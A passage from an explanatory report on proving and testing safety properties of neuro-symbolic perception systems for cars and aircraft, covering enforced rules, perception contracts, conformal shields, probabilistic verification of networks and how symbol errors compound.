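The first kind of proof requires the system to apply its rules whenever it computes an output. Mättas and colleagues distinguish soft constraints, which only penalize violations, from enforced ones, which the system cannot break, and certified ones, which come with a check or proof. Belle and Marcus note that a network trained with a penalty may still break the rule after training. If the rules are enforced, a solver can check every combination of symbols, about two million for 21 yes-or-no symbols. It can prove, for example, that the car never accelerates when the "red light" symbol is true, and this proof holds even if the front end confuses red lights with pedestrians.

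Engineers can extend such a proof to the outside world by assuming a limit on perception errors. A perception contract sets this limit by giving, for each true situation, the range of estimates the network may produce. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that engineers can use such a contract to prove that a car stays in its lane. But they can only test whether the network satisfies the contract, because the network and its surroundings are too complex for a proof.

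Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, studied a shield, a set of rules that blocks risky actions. Their example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway using a camera. The shield allows an action only if the risk of failure over the next few steps, assuming the best later choices, is at most λ. They prove that with perfect perception,

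P(failure within n steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ,

provided that the aircraft starts in a safe position and always has an allowed action. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in their experiments, the limit for 30 steps is about 96%, so the theorem promises very little. Reducing λ to 0.001 lowers the limit to about 3%, but a shield that strict may often leave the aircraft with no allowed action.

To allow for perception errors, Scarbro and colleagues have the network report a set of possible positions that should include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then permits only actions that are safe for every position in the set. In simulations, this generally reduced failures. Demanding a higher probability made the sets larger and often left the aircraft with no permitted action. They have not yet proved a safety theorem for this version. The 95% figure assumes that the test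 images come from the same mix of positions that the aircraft will encounter, but the shield changes that mix.

A guarantee can also fail when the surroundings change. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate a safety guarantee from perception errors in one setting, then use new data to estimate how likely the same error model is to fit another. They tested this on a simulated agent that had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. In the original setting, the agent always succeeded, and confidence in the error model was between 65% and 78%. When they shifted the position estimates by 2.45 units in a 12-by-12 area, the agent succeeded only 50.5% of the time, and at 3 units only 2.5%. Confidence fell to zero in both cases, so the check correctly flagged the change. However, they left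 out smaller shifts because they could not clearly classify them. They also reported the median confidence over all positions, which can hide a few dangerous positions.

### Proofs that include the network

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, include the networks in the proof. In their driving example, one network detects red lights and stopped cars, and another chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rule says that the car must brake if there is a red light or a stopped car ahead. The probability that the networks' outputs satisfy it is

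P = P(brake) + P(accelerate) · (1 − P(red light)) · (1 − P(car ahead)).

If these probabilities are 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. The researchers combine the networks and this formula into one calculation. For each test image, they then try to prove that P stays above 0.5 for every change to the pixels within a given limit.

They proved that the system would follow the rule for 96.8% of the images when each pixel value could change by 0.00001, for 82.6% at 0.0001, and for none at 0.001. These guarantees cover only extremely small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The method is approximate, so a missing proof doesn't mean that the system would break the rule.

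They also do not prove that the car brakes at red lights. If the first network misses a red light and the second accelerates, the formula still gives a probability close to 1, because the rule applies to the light the first network reports, not to the actual light.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) explain in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that such proofs need a network to define the symbols, because nobody can write an exact definition of a stop sign in terms of pixels. If anyone could, there would be no need to train a detector. They therefore use a second network as the definition and prove statements such as "if this network detects a stop sign, the car slows down". They recommend training the second network on different data so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes, and suggest that regulators could supply standard versions. Marconato and colleagues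 point out that a badly grounded "pedestrian" symbol would undermine a proof that a car always stops for pedestrians.

### How symbol errors add up

If a front end reports 21 symbols, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, all 21 will be right about 65% of the time (0.98²¹).

Manginas and colleagues' results for adding handwritten digits show a similar pattern. With pixel changes of up to 0.001, they could prove the sum stable for 90.6% of pairs of digits. If each digit contributes independently, the figure for a single digit is √0.906, or about 95.2%, so the figure for sums of five digits should be about 78%. The measured figure was 76.7%, or 78.3% with a more exact method.

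Errors in symbols from the same image are often correlated. For example, a network that mistakes one bird species for another will probably get many of the bird's attributes wrong. The errors then cluster in fewer images, so more descriptions are entirely right than the calculation suggests.

Most decisions also depend on only a few symbols. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian, a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle. If a pedestrian is the only reason to stop, the car needs only that symbol to be right, so it stops at least 98% of the time. To keep driving on a clear road, it needs all four to be right, which happens about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). The other 17 symbols do not affect either decision.

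The same difference affects an auditor. After a stop, the auditor only has to confirm that one reason for stopping was present. If the car drove on, the auditor has to confirm that all four were absent, and a pedestrian the network missed appears in the log only as "no pedestrian".

### Inspecting and testing the front end

Researchers can apply interpretability methods for neural networks to the front end, such as probes, which are small models trained to read a symbol from a network's internal activity. Koh and colleagues used probes to read bird symbols from an end-to-end network. The probes got 9.3% of the symbols wrong, compared with 3.4% or less for networks trained to report the symbols. A probe also doesn't show how to change one symbol inside the network, so engineers cannot easily use it to test whether that symbol affects the output.

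Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most influence a symbol. In the dermatology study, the six participants who had these maps as well as the symbols diagnosed 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 75.0% for the six without maps, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). A map can show that "plaque" depends on the wrong part of the skin, but highlighting the right part does not prove that the network has recognized a plaque. Saliency maps are therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than for showing that a symbol is correct.

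A single symbol is usually easier to test than a whole decision. People agree more readily on whether a picture contains a pedestrian than on what a car should do next, and they can reuse the labelled pictures after the rules change. Training on symbols may also make a system rely less on irrelevant details. Koh and colleagues trained bird models on photographs in which each species had its own type of background, then changed the backgrounds. The end-to-end model misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for models with symbols. The models with symbols got only about 7% of the symbols wrong, probably because species with different backgrounds share attributes such as black wings.

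Testing each symbol separately takes far fewer pictures than testing every combination. If a front end makes no mistakes on a symbol in 150 randomly chosen pictures, the developer can be about 95% confident that its error rate for that symbol is below 2% on pictures of that kind. Covering every combination of 21 symbols would take about two million pictures. But separate tests can miss errors that occur only when symbols are combined. A detector may recognize pedestrians and bicycles separately and still fail when a pedestrian is pushing a bicycle, as happened in Tempe.
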